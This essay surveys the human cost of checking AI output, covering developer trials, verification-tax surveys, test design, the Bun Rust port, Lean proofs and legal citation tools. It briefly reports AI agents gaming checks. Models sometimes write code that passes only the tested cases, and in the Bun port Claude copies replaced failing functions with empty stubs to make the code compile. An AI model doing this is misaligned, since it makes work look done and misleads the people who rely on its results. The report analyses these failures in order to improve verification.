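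Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, argues that a task twice as big needs twice as much human effort. Liang treats a task as a series of decisions, some routine and some novel. A decision is novel if the AI system can't predict what the user wants. The user has to specify the novel decisions, check the output, correct errors and divide up the work, and each of these takes time in proportion to the size of the task. A better system reduces the effort per decision, but total effort still grows in proportion to the task's size.

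Liang's second dimension is how far a program can check the output. The table lists Liang's examples and the human effort per decision when 10% or 80% of decisions are novel, calculated from one of the paper's formulas. A value of 1 is the effort of specifying one novel decision.

| | Fully checkable by a program | Not checkable by a program |
|---|---|---|
| **10% novel** | Routine bug fixes: 0.04 | Standard reports: 0.17 |
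| **80% novel** | New algorithm with a set of tests: 0.18 | Product strategy: 0.87 |

The constants in the formula are illustrative, so the exact values mean little, but the pattern is plausible. Automatic checks reduce the effort of a mostly novel job to about that of a routine job without such checks. They can't remove the effort entirely, because when a test rejects an answer, the user still has to work out the right one.

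Liang acknowledges that the proportional growth is built into the assumptions, and calls the step from them to the result "essentially bookkeeping". The result therefore depends on whether the assumptions hold. One is that checking time grows in proportion to the output. This fails if a program can do the checking, and can fail if an estimate of the error rate is enough, since the sample needed for that hardly grows with the size of the batch. Another is that the AI system doesn't learn during a task. If it asked about a client's preferences once and then applied them throughout, the hundredth page would need much less guidance than the first. Liang considers this the most likely way for the framework to fail.

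The paper also seems too pessimistic about reliability. If each step of a task succeeds 99% of the time, a task of 100 steps succeeds only 37% of the time. Someone would have to check every 22 steps to keep each stretch of work at least 80% reliable. At 99.9% per step, they would only have to check every 223 steps, a tenfold reduction, whereas Liang argues that improvements in AI reduce the number of checks only slowly. The number of checks still grows with the size of the task, but it can become very small.

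A direct test would be to give people AI help on tasks of increasing size and record how much human time each one takes. If a task ten times as large regularly took only twice as much human time, with no loss of quality, Liang's main claim would be false for that kind of work.

### Studies of developers

The best evidence on whether AI saves time comes from a randomised trial that measured the total time spent on each task, including checking. In early 2025, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, recruited 16 experienced developers of open-source software. The developers supplied 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each one. They took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

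METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools. For developers returning from the first experiment, METR (2026) estimates that AI cut task time by 18%, although the interval runs from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For new recruits, it estimates a 4% reduction, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase. By these estimates, a task that takes 100 minutes without AI would have taken 119 minutes with it in early 2025, and later about 82 minutes for returning developers or 96 for new recruits.

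METR's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) describes the new data as an unreliable signal because developers choose whether to take part and which tasks to submit. A developer who expects AI to save three hours on a task has good reason not to submit it to an experiment that may forbid AI, and one who can no longer imagine working without AI may not take part at all. The remaining tasks are probably those where AI helps least. METR therefore thinks AI probably did speed developers up by late 2025, and that the speedup may be much larger than these estimates suggest for the developers and tasks missing from the experiment.

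The trials timed the developers who did the tasks, so they show little about how much work the code created for colleagues. Inc. Russia describes a 2026 survey of 377 engineers and team leaders in the United States and Europe by LeadDev, a publisher for software managers. Half said that pull requests per developer had risen by at least 25% since their teams adopted AI. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague usually reviews before it goes in. Of those surveyed, 67% said the changes had also grown larger, and 45% called review the main obstacle to releasing software on time.

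If reviewers in those teams spent as long on each request as before, their workload rose by at least a quarter. If their workload rose by less, they must have reviewed faster, perhaps with AI, or less carefully. Although 82% of respondents said people still reviewed most or all AI-written code by hand, 58% said they grasped only its general purpose. These figures are respondents' own impressions, so they are much weaker evidence than METR's timings.

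JetBrains, which makes programming tools, surveyed 28,945 developers for a report published in November 2026. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026), 58% said they had to spend more time reviewing AI output, and 42% said they spent more time correcting or rewriting it. But among regular AI users, 76% said they coded faster and 73% said they were more productive overall. Developers can spend more time on review and still save time overall. For example, someone who used to write for six hours and review for one might now write for two and review for three, finishing two hours earlier.

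The same survey suggests that few organisations know how much time AI saves them. ITmedia's *「JavaScriptを抜いた」 10年かけて首位になった言語は？* (2026) reports that 51% of technical managers said their organisation tracked its AI token use, while only 28% said it tracked time saved. Yet more managers considered time saved a useful measure (39%) than token use (30%).

The benefit may depend on experience, as Catalini and colleagues' model would predict. ITmedia's *「AIが得意なのはベテラン開発者の時短だった」 若手が採られない時代に積み上がる「人材負債」* (2026) describes a survey by the research firm SlashData in which 62% of AI tool users with at least 16 years' experience said the tools had reduced their time on repetitive work, and 25% said the tools had increased it. Among those with two years or less, 42% reported a reduction and 44% an increase. This is only weak support for the model, because although senior developers may spot bad output faster,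 they also do different work and may write better prompts.

### Surveys of the "verification tax"

Several companies have published much more precise figures for how much of the time AI saves is spent checking its output. Accounting Today's *Time saved by AI partially canceled out by time spent checking AI* collects some of them. Sage, which sells accounting software, found that 48% of finance professionals spent at least 15 hours a week on verification, which it called a "verification tax". Foxit, which sells document software, found that executives saved 4 hours 36 minutes a week with AI and spent 4 hours 20 minutes checking its output, while other users saved 3 hours 36 minutes and spent 3 hours 50 minutes checking. Workday, which sells personnel and finance software, estimated that correcting and rewriting poor output used up 37% of the time saved.

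These figures are weak evidence, mainly because they rely on people's own estimates. METR (2025) considers "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" a more robust lesson from its first trial than the finding that AI slows developers down. A respondent who says that AI saves 3.6 hours a week has to guess how long the work would have taken without it, which is hard even with careful timesheets.

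Foxit's users may also have already subtracted checking time when they reported saving 3.6 hours, in which case subtracting it again would make a real gain look like a loss. Accountants checked figures before they had AI, so we can't tell how many of Sage's 15 hours AI added without knowing how long they spent checking then.

Sonar surveyed over 1,100 people, some of them from its own user community, and announced a "verification bottleneck". It may well be right, but Sonar sells code-checking tools, and that commercial interest makes it more likely to ask about the problem and to put it in the headline.

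Some results are also hard to believe. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) reports that in Atlassian's surveys, the share of developers who said AI saved them ten or more hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year. METR's trials suggest larger savings over roughly the same period. Perhaps Atlassian surveyed different people, or developers became more realistic in their estimates. It is less likely that AI tools became so much less useful, since they improved a great deal that year.

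The surveys do agree on the direction, and it seems safe to conclude that many people spend more time on review than they used to. In LeadDev's survey, 38% said that AI had slowed code review and 25% said it had sped it up. In a survey by the outsourcing firm BairesDev, reported by Inc. Russia, 67% of 705 developers said they spent more time checking AI output than a year earlier. But a manager can't tell from these surveys whether the extra time cancels 10% of the time AI saves or all of it. The manager would learn more from timing 40 similar tasks, with 20 chosen at random to be done with AI and the other 20 done without it.

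### When someone else does the checking

So far, the person who saved time on the draft has also spent time reviewing it. But people can skip the review and leave it to whoever receives the work. *AI Debt* (2026), a conceptual article that has not been peer reviewed, compares this with technical debt, the future work that programmers create for themselves by taking shortcuts. *AI Debt* points out that with AI output, the work often passes to someone else, such as a judge, teacher, manager, client or colleague, who has to check, correct or reject the output.

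Suppose an analyst saves an hour by sending out an AI-written report without reading it, and eight colleagues each spend 15 minutes puzzling over a table that turns out to be wrong. The company has lost an hour overall, yet a survey of the analyst's productivity would record a gain. The colleagues may also take longer to find the fault than the analyst would have, since they don't know which files the figures should have come from. If one of them has already used the table in a budget, the budget needs correcting too.

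"Workslop", AI-generated work that looks good but lacks the substance to be useful, appears to be fairly common. In September 2025, the coaching company BetterUp and the Stanford Social Media Lab reported on a survey of 1,150 full-time employees in the United States. According to Accounting Today, 40% had received workslop in the previous month. About 40% of it passed between colleagues of equal rank, and 18% went from employees to their managers. Recipients judged whether AI had produced the work and whether it was any good, so the figures may include some bad work that people wrote themselves.

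When a lawyer files a brief without checking its citations, several other people may have to check them. If each citation takes three minutes to look up, the lawyer could have checked 40 of them in two hours. Instead, the opposing lawyer may spend those two hours and bill them to a client who had nothing to do with the brief. The judge's staff may spend another two, and any false citation they find leads to further filings and perhaps a hearing. The lawyer's own client can also suffer if the court stops believing the rest of the argument. A fine shifts some of this burden back to the lawyer, but only when somebody catches the false citation.

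Software users can be in a similar position. Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time. It may be doing* describes studies in which developers using AI released more software but worked longer hours and fixed problems after the code had gone live. By then, customers may have lost time or data, and the developer's R doesn't include those losses.

Catalini and colleagues make the same point about whole firms, which may profit from using unchecked AI output while other people bear much of the risk. The break-even calculation can correct for this by counting everyone's time. For the analyst's report, that means including the two hours colleagues spent because the analyst skipped the review. A one-hour check that would have prevented this is then clearly worthwhile, although the analyst has little reason to think so, since skipping it saves them an hour.

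## Checking output with tests and formal proofs

People skip reviews because reviewing takes time. An automated test takes almost none, so it can cover every draft, but someone first has to specify the conditions correct output must meet, precisely enough for a program to check them. If a test takes two hours to write and saves three minutes of reading per draft, it makes up the time spent writing it after 40 drafts.

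Stating the whole requirement is hard. Suppose a developer asks an AI system for a program that sorts invoices by date, and tests that no invoice in the result has an earlier date than the one before it. A program that returns an empty list passes. The developer can rule this out by also testing that the result contains exactly the same invoices as the input. But neither test checks the order of invoices with the same date, which matters if the company numbers them in sequence.

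### Writing a test

1. Write the test before seeing the output. Someone who has just read a plausible answer may take it as the expected result, and the test will then accept any mistakes in it.
2. Keep the test out of the generator's hands. Models sometimes satisfy a test without doing the task, for example by writing code that gives right answers only for the cases in the test. The user can show the model a few cases and hold the rest back.
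3. Include cases that should fail. If nobody has ever seen the test reject anything, a clean result may only mean that the test is broken or switched off.
4. Read what the test doesn't cover. For the invoices, that might include missing dates, or dates like 03/04, which could be in March or April. Someone has to check these another way or accept the risk.

### Equivalents outside software

Other professions used automatic checks long before they had AI, and most of them work on AI output too.

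| Check | How it works | A fault it catches | A fault it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control total | Add up the source figures first, then compare the sum with the total in the output | An invoice left out | An amount posted to the wrong account |
| Reconciliation | Compare two records that should agree, such as a ledger and a bank statement | A payment entered twice | A payment for goods that never arrived |
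| Unit check | Carry the units through the calculation | A drug dose per minute used as a dose per hour | A wrong factor that has no units |
| Second method | Recalculate the answer a different way | A mistake in a formula | A wrong figure that both methods use |
| Cross-reference check | Look up every clause that a contract refers to | A reference to a deleted clause | A reference to the wrong clause |

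A unit check can miss a fourfold error in an engineering calculation. For a beam of length L under a uniform load of w per unit length, the greatest bending moment is wL²/8 if the beam rests on a support at each end, and wL²/2 if it is fixed at one end and free at the other. Both formulas have the same units, so a draft that used the wrong one would pass the check.

A second method could catch that mistake if it doesn't start from the same formula. For a loan of £200,000 over 25 years at 0.5% a month, the standard formula gives a monthly payment of about £1,289. An accountant can check this by building the repayment schedule row by row and seeing whether the balance reaches zero after 300 payments. But if the draft uses the wrong interest rate from the contract, both methods will give the same wrong answer.

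### How many faults get through

Suppose an AI system writes 100 drafts, 20 of which are faulty. A test catches 90% of the faulty drafts and wrongly rejects 5% of the sound ones. It therefore rejects 18 faulty drafts and four sound ones, and the other 78 pass. Two of those 78 are faulty, which is a residual error rate of 2.6%.

If the test caught only half of the faulty drafts, ten would pass along with the same 76 sound ones, and the residual error rate would be 10/86, or 11.6%. Because the weaker test passes more drafts, anyone who looked only at the pass rate would think the drafts had improved.

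The rate also depends on how good the drafts were to begin with. The table gives the residual error rate for two AI systems, assuming that each test wrongly rejects 5% of sound drafts:

| | 20 of 100 drafts faulty | 5 of 100 drafts faulty |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 20% | 5% |
| Test catches half | 11.6% | 2.7% |
| Test catches 90% | 2.6% | 0.6% |

A weak test on the better system leaves about as many errors as a strong test on the worse one.

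Users rarely know what share of faults their test catches, but they can estimate it by planting some. If a test catches 18 of 20 planted faults, the 95% confidence interval for its true catch rate runs from about 68% to 99%. For the system with 20 faulty drafts in 100, the residual error rate could then be from about 0.3% to 8%. If the planted faults don't resemble the ones the AI system makes, the estimate will be biased, and planting more won't correct it.

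A second test helps only if it catches faults the first one misses. If it also catches 90% of faults and its misses are independent of the first test's, the residual error rate falls from 2.6% to about 0.3%. If it misses the same two drafts, the rate rises slightly, to 2.7%, because the second test rejects a few more sound drafts.

Letting the AI system revise its work until it passes can increase the number of faulty drafts that pass. Suppose it revises all 22 rejected drafts until they pass, but five still have faults the test doesn't cover. All 100 drafts have now passed, and seven are faulty, including two that passed the first time.

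### When the test itself is wrong

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. A model tries to fix each one, and the fix counts as successful if it passes tests from the project. For years, AI companies used the results as evidence of how well their models could program.

The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* describes a benchmark audit that OpenAI released in February 2026. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them (82 problems) had tests that rejected correct solutions. Those 82 make up 16% of the benchmark, even if the 362 problems that weren't examined are all sound. For example, a test can require a function name that the task description never mentions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training,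 so a pass could reflect memory instead of skill.

Tests can also pass code that a project's maintainers, the people who decide what goes into it, would reject. METR asked maintainers to review AI-written changes that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests, and *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) estimates that they would reject about half. Some of those changes did fix the problem, but maintainers also need code that other people can read and change later. If "fit for its purpose" means ready to go into the project, the residual error rate after the tests was about 50%. The models were from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

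### The Bun port

In May 2026 Jarred Sumner used AI to translate Bun, a program that runs software written in JavaScript, from one programming language to another. Bun had 535,496 lines of code, and the translation took 11 days. Sumner relied mainly on existing tests to check whether the program, which has over 22 million downloads a month, still worked. He has a commercial interest in the result he describes, because Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and he used a pre-release version of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.

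In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) explains that Bun kept crashing and leaking memory. Bun was originally written in Zig, where programmers have to release memory themselves, and it is easy to forget or to do it twice. Rust's compiler rejects many of these mistakes before the program can run.

Bun's developers had written its tests in TypeScript, so the tests could run unchanged on both versions. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) calls this a crucial factor in the port. On one Linux system, the tests made about 1.39 million individual checks.

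About 64 copies of Claude worked at once, some writing or fixing code and others reviewing it. The first complete attempt to compile the new code produced around 16,000 errors. Some copies, told to get the code to compile, replaced the functions causing errors with empty stubs, and Sumner had to change their instructions. Once the program ran, 972 test files failed on the main test servers, and two days later only 23 did. On 14 May every test passed on all six platforms. Sumner confirmed that the tests were really running, tried some commands by hand, and merged the new version. He puts the cost of the model at about $165,000 and estimates that three engineers would have needed a year.

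Even this large test suite missed some bugs. Sumner lists 19 known regressions, features that worked before the port but failed after it, and says his team has fixed them all. In one, a single line both checked a condition and added a file to a list. In Zig that line always runs, but the Rust compiler removes such checks from the finished program, and here it also removed the step that added the file. In another, Claude left in a placeholder value that cut the number of long file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000, a limit some real projects exceeded. A third made Bun crash on certain text files with an odd number of bytes. A person reading the code could easily miss any of these, since the old and new lines look much the same.

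The tests also produced at least one false alarm. One test expected Bun to report an error when a file nested tables 25,000 levels deep. The Rust version failed because it used memory more efficiently and could read the file. Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust* reports critics' claims that the developers had adapted some tests to let the new version pass. Sumner says the team didn't skip or delete any tests, but that doesn't rule out edits, and someone presumably had to edit the nested-tables test. Such an edit is legitimate, but the need for it is a good reason to have a person approve every change to a test.

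Kelley (2026), in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, raises a more basic objection by asking why anyone should trust the tests to catch the bugs in a million new lines when the same tests had missed the bugs that made Sumner want to leave Zig. The question is a good one, even though Kelley created Zig and had fallen out with Bun.

Part of the answer is that the tests only had to show this time that the new version behaved like the old one, which is easier than finding every bug in either. The Rust compiler then caught many of the memory errors that the tests had missed, except in the roughly 4% of the code marked "unsafe", where it checks less. Sumner reports that the new version fixes 128 bugs from the last Zig release. In one benchmark, memory use after 2,000 runs fell from 6,745 MB to 609 MB.

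But Kelley is right that passing the old tests was weak evidence about anything they didn't cover. After the merge, Sumner's team started continuously testing Bun's parsers, the parts that read code and data files, on machine-generated input. By July, 100 billion runs had led to around 15 proposed fixes.

More defects appeared after the first stable Rust release on 20 August. Bun's release notes for the next version, 1.4.1, label at least 15 of the bugs it fixed as regressions in 1.4.0. One made network requests time out too early if their limit was four seconds or less, and another made Bun throw an error instead of deleting a folder. The notes don't show which of these the port caused. The same release also contained rewritten networking modules and many new features (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026, *Bun 1.4*), so some of the regressions probably had other causes.

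The tests seem to have been good enough for this job, mainly because the old program gave the right answer for every case they covered. A team writing a new program with AI has no old version to compare it with and would have to write those tests first.

### What a machine-checked proof guarantees

Tests cover only the cases that somebody thought to include, while a formal proof covers every case. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, the user writes a statement and a proof in code, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms or earlier results. The check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how plausible it looks. If the kernel accepts a proof with no gaps or extra axioms, the statement is true unless the kernel has a bug.

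The guarantee applies only to the statement in the code, which may differ from what the user meant. For example, the twin prime conjecture, which is unsolved, is that for every number n, there is a prime p larger than n such that p + 2 is also prime. If someone left out "larger than n" when translating this into Lean, p = 3 would satisfy the statement for every n, because 3 and 5 are both prime. Lean would accept a very short proof, and the conjecture would seem to be solved.

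Contradictory assumptions cause a similar problem. If a theorem begins "let n be a positive whole number less than 1", Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion, because no such number exists. A formula that looks right on paper can also mean something else in Lean, which evaluates 2 − 3 as 0 when working with natural numbers.

A person therefore has to read the formal statement and every definition it depends on. It helps to find an example that satisfies all the assumptions, and to test the definitions on cases with known answers. For a long proof, this is far less work than checking each step. But the reader must know both Lean and the subject, and the statement alone can be long if the theorem uses many new definitions.

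OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model in October 2026. *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026) supplies Lean proofs for many of them and warns that the results without formal proofs could contain errors. As an illustration, if an expert needed 20 hours to check each manuscript, checking all 722 would take about eight years of full-time work. If every manuscript had a Lean proof and its statement took two hours to check, the total would be less than a year. With a difference that large, mathematicians might reasonably start with the formalised results, but they would still have to find out whether each one is new and interesting, which Lean doesn't check.

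### The AdaBoost counterexample

Computer checks also help with proofs that nobody has translated into Lean. Wang (2026), in *Resolving AdaBoost Cycling with LLMs*, used AI to answer a question open since 2012. The AdaBoost algorithm combines many weak rules for classifying examples into a stronger one. At each step it picks the rule that does best on the weighted examples, then gives more weight to the ones that rule got wrong. Three researchers had asked whether the weights always settle into a repeating cycle.

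Wang answers no, with a counterexample in which AdaBoost's weights never settle into a cycle. The counterexample combines two small problems, and AdaBoost works on one at a time in bursts of five steps. In the long run, the first problem gets about 40.26% of the bursts. If the weights settled into a cycle, that share would be a ratio of whole numbers, but the exact share is an irrational number, which can't be written as such a ratio.

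Wang needed a proof because, however long AdaBoost ran without cycling, a cycle could still begin later. Wang reduced part of the argument to 16 finite statements that a program could check, using exact fractions to avoid rounding errors. A second program repeated the main calculations with different algebra software. Wang points out that the two programs follow the same specification and share some code, so a mistake in the specification would affect both. To help readers check for such a mistake, the paper lists each statement next to the step of the proof that uses it. People still have to check the rest of the proof by reading it.

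The paper's table of time spent covers only the response times of GPT-5.4 Pro, the model that did most of the mathematics. Verification took 12 hours and 30 minutes of the total 64 hours and 4 minutes, or about a fifth. The table leaves out human time, so it doesn't show how much of the whole project went into checking. Wang reports that it took about two weeks to develop the construction with the models and over a month to verify it. The paper doesn't log the hours people worked in either period, but it says that human review took longer than producing the solution, mainly because the model's explanations had gaps and ambiguities. Having the models criticise their own solution reduced the number of false claims but didn't catch every error.

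Wang still thinks the models saved a great deal of effort, since the problem had been open for well over a decade. That seems right and fits the break-even calculation, because a month of review is easy to justify when H is measured in years.

Newer models made the result easier to check by cutting the counterexample from 10³⁰ examples to 2,500 and halving the number of regions the proof had to examine. For long technical work, it may be worth asking for a simpler version before the slow part of the review begins.

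## Checking output against sources and records

Tests and proofs can't establish what a court held in 2007 or what a patient told her doctor last week. To check a claim like that, someone has to compare it with the court's opinion or a recording of the visit. For a legal citation, the lawyer needs to answer five questions:

1. Does the source exist? The lawyer looks up the citation and confirms that the volume and page number lead to a case of that name.
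2. Is the quotation exact? Searching the opinion for the quoted words settles this.
3. Does the source support the claim? Someone has to read the passage, and enough around it to see whether the court was stating its own view or describing an argument it went on to reject.
4. Is the source still good authority? A later court may have overruled it. Lawyers check this with a citator, a database that lists later decisions mentioning a case and flags those that criticise or overrule it.
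5. Did the draft leave out anything contrary? The lawyer searches each legal issue afresh, without relying on the draft's list of cases.

This order mostly puts quick questions before slow ones. If the lookup turns up several invented cases, the lawyer can reject the draft without reading the real ones.

A citation can pass the early checks and still be useless. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) gives the example of asking the AI tools in Westlaw and LexisNexis whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity as a defence. The answer sounds reasonable and cites a real case, but the case doesn't say what the tool claims. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) recounts an error that is harder to spot, in which Lexis+ AI presented a rule from *Arturo D.* as good law and cited the decision that had overruled it.

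Whether a source supports a claim also depends on where and when it applies. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026), a position paper, argues that evaluators should consider the jurisdiction, the date, the court and the stage of the case. A Texas decision doesn't bind an Ohio court, even if the brief quotes it accurately. Williams mentions a New York judge who considers it a major problem that AI-generated filings sometimes ignore the appeal court whose decisions are binding. Every case in such a filing may be real and correctly quoted, so only a fresh search would reveal the problem.

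### What it costs to check 40 citations

Suppose 20 of the 40 citations come with a quotation, and the brief argues four legal issues. The lawyer takes three minutes to look up a citation, one to compare a quotation with the source, and six to read the source and judge whether it supports the brief's point. Checking a case in the citator takes one minute, plus five more for each of the six cases it flags. Searching for contrary authority takes 45 minutes per issue. These times are assumptions, and a difficult case could take much longer.

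| Question | Minutes by hand | Minutes with software |
|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | 120 | 17 |
| Is the quotation exact? | 20 | 10 |
| Does it support the claim? | 240 | 240 |
| Is it still good authority? | 70 | 35 |
| Is anything contrary missing? | 180 | 180 |
| Total | 630 | 482 |

A program takes five of the 17 minutes to look up all 40 citations, and the lawyer takes the other 12 to look up the four it can't find. That one-in-ten failure rate is realistic. CourtListener, a free database of American opinions, had no match for 2,854 of the 27,949 citations that Liu and colleagues collected from federal appeal briefs written before the AI era. A missing result therefore doesn't prove that a case is invented, so the lawyer has to look for it elsewhere.

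Software saves about two and a half hours. Reading for support and searching for contrary authority take seven of the remaining eight. A lawyer with only two hours could spend one on the three quick checks and the other reading the ten citations that matter most to the argument.

AI can do some of the reading, but not reliably. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from real briefs and gave several models tools to search for the sources. GPT-5 caught the most errors, 84%. It found 95% of the altered quotations, 83% of the misstated holdings and 53% of the wrong page numbers, but about six in ten of its flags were false alarms. Claude Code, an AI agent running the newer model Opus 4.8, was wrong in only about one in four of its flags, but it missed 37% of the errors.

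Some false alarms came from gaps in CourtListener, the free database. Of 132 genuine citations it lacked, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% as errors and GPT-5 flagged 25%. The 83% detection rate for misstated holdings may be too high for real filings, since a model had deliberately altered many of the holdings and a slight overstatement is probably harder to notice. For quotations, an ordinary text search is better than a language model wherever the full opinion is available, because it will catch even a single changed word every time.

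### Asking for output that is cheap to check

The user can make the slow reading faster by asking for the draft in a suitable form:

- Give the page or paragraph for every source.
- Copy the supporting passage word for word next to the claim, along with the sentences before and after it.
- Show every calculation and where each figure came from.
- Put one claim in each sentence, with its own source.
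- Mark any claim that has no source.

For example, a draft might cite one case for the sentence "Courts in this state enforce non-compete clauses of up to two years if the employer paid for them." That sentence makes three claims, about enforcement, length and payment, and the case may support only the first. If the draft cites sources for each claim separately, a checker can easily see which claims lack support.

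Calculations are also easier to check when the AI shows the inputs and their source. A lawyer given only the total, "The tenant owes $184,000," doesn't know where to look, but can check "40 months at $4,600, from page 3 of the lease" in a minute, and may remember that the tenant had paid for two of those months.

Ma breaks the checking of a research paper into six tasks: identifying the main claims, finding the evidence for each, working out the assumptions, deciding whether the evidence supports the claims, judging whether the methods suit the question, and keeping track of the limitations. A well-organised draft does most of the first two tasks and may state some of the assumptions, but the reader still has to make the judgements.

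Even so, if copied passages cut the reading time from six minutes per citation to three, the lawyer saves two hours, nearly as much as the software saved in total. If the passages go into an appendix to the brief, they may save time for the opposing lawyer and the judge's clerk too.

Some conclusions depend on several sources together, so giving each claim its own source doesn't always work. Ma's own argument that AI has weakened the filters on bad research, for example, needs evidence both that papers now take less work to write and that the work of checking them hasn't fallen to match. In such cases the draft should list the sources together and show how they combine to support the conclusion, so that the reader can check that step too.

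Ma has built a prototype that stores a paper's claims and evidence as a network and warns the author if a claim marked as supported has no evidence linked to it. The prototype can't assess the quality of the evidence, and Ma describes the saving in checking time as a hypothesis that nobody has fully tested. A lawyer should search the original court opinion for each passage the AI system quotes from it, in case the system invented the passage.

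### Whether explanations help people check

Many AI systems explain their answers, but earlier experiments mostly found that explanations didn't reduce over-reliance, meaning accepting an AI system's answer when it is wrong. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, suggested that people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain from it. If checking an explanation is as much work as doing the task, they may as well accept the answer.

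In one study, people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI system. When the mazes were harder, explanations reduced over-reliance compared with showing the answer alone. When the explanations were harder to understand, people used them less and over-relied more. Over-reliance also fell when people could earn a larger bonus for doing the task properly.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) reviews earlier studies and concludes that explanations of an AI's answer are useful only to the extent that they let people verify it. Anyone can check a route drawn through a maze by tracing it to see whether it crosses a wall. But if a system predicts that a borrower will default and lists the factors it considered, the reader still can't tell whether the prediction is right. Fok and Weld think most tasks don't allow easy verification, whatever form the explanation takes.

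This supports asking for copied passages instead of a paragraph on why each case is relevant. The lawyer can compare a passage with the claim, while an argument for relevance is more text to check and may make a false claim more persuasive. But legal work differs from the maze experiments. Tracing a route through a maze takes seconds, while a lawyer also has to search a database to confirm that each case exists. A more direct test would give lawyers briefs with the same planted errors, include copied passages in half of the briefs, and record how long the lawyers took and how many errors they missed.

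*Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) applies a similar idea to summaries of depositions, the sworn testimony witnesses give before a trial. It assumes the summaries will contain errors and shows the reviewer which facts are missing and which statements the testimony doesn't support. Copied passages can't reveal missing facts, but a program can look for them in the deposition's full transcript.

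### Error rates of legal research tools

Specialist legal research tools retrieve documents from a database and give them to the model along with the question. This reduces invented cases, but the tool may retrieve the wrong document or misread the right one. These tools usually select documents whose wording resembles the question, so a rule they retrieve may not apply in the relevant state or may no longer be in force.

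Magesh, Surani and colleagues put more than 200 questions to three of these tools for *Hallucination-Free?* (2025, first released in 2024). They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement. The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of questions. Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research answered 42% accurately. In one answer, Lexis+ AI applied an abortion standard that the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022.

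Those products are now old, and LLRX notes that the study doesn't cover their successors, Westlaw's CoCounsel and Lexis's Protégé. The successors make mistakes too. beSpacific's *"Hallucinations" by West and Lexis AI?* (2026) describes *U.S. v. Farris*, in which a federal appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with CoCounsel. Demir mentions a federal case from October 2026 in which the person who wrote the filings admitted copying legal points from Westlaw's AI and never checking them. But these cases can't show how often the tools go wrong.

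*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a follow-up. It used 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance to test the Westlaw and Lexis tools for comparing state laws. Westlaw AI got 58% right and Lexis+ AI 64%, which is poor when guessing would get about half. The task was harder and narrower than the one Magesh and colleagues set, so the scores don't show that the products got worse.

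The two tools also failed in different ways. Westlaw AI found 91% of the laws that existed, but half of its "yes" answers were wrong, so its users should focus on checking whether each source supports the claim. Lexis+ AI was right in 69% of its "yes" answers but missed 71% of the laws, so its users would do better to search for what it left out.

Afane and colleagues' team had helped develop a rival research tool, STARA, which scored 83%. They found that many of its apparent errors were actually gaps in the answer key, a survey that government lawyers had spent over six months compiling. For example, the survey had missed five states' programmes for unemployed people starting businesses. Correcting these gaps raised STARA's score to 92%. The team didn't make the same corrections for Westlaw and Lexis, so those tools' true scores could be somewhat higher too.

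In Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), three specialist products scored 78% to 81% for accuracy on 200 questions from law firms, and ChatGPT scored 80%. All four scored higher than lawyers working without AI. The specialist products averaged six points higher than ChatGPT for citing valid sources. However, neither Westlaw nor Lexis took part, and companies could withdraw their products before publication. The lawyers may also have lost marks for giving shorter answers.

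Williams points out that such studies use different methods, so the rise from 65% to 80% isn't evidence of progress. The studies also don't measure how serious the errors are or how easily a lawyer would notice them.

Error rates also depend heavily on whether they are measured per claim or per answer. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, tested eight experimental systems on European data protection law and a national civil code. For the best system, built on GPT-5, 1.5% of claims about data protection lacked support, but 20% of answers contained at least one such claim. The figures are consistent because the answers averaged 18 claims each. If errors were independent, 1 − 0.985¹⁸, or 24%, of answers would contain one. A vendor could therefore truthfully advertise 98.5% accuracy for a tool even if users found a fault in one of every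 five answers.

Das and colleagues also found high error rates on questions with a false premise, so asking "Does the regulation set a deadline?" is safer than asking "Why does the regulation set a 30-day deadline?"

### A doctor's note and the recording

Some doctors use AI systems that record a patient's visit and draft the note for the medical file. Suppose a patient says she stopped taking her blood pressure tablets in March, but the note lists them as a current medication. The doctor can find the mistake by playing the recording, but replaying a 15-minute visit takes 15 minutes, and writing the note by hand might have taken less.

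The doctor can instead check the items that would do the most harm if wrong, such as drugs, doses, allergies and the treatment plan. If the note links each item to the moment in the recording when someone mentioned it, checking eight items at 20 seconds each takes less than three minutes.

Clicking the links in the note won't reveal omissions. If the patient said that her father died of a heart attack at 45 and the note leaves it out, there is no link to click. The doctor may remember it if she reads the note straight after the visit, but probably not at the end of a day with 20 patients. A program could also list facts in the transcript that don't appear in the note, as with the deposition summaries.

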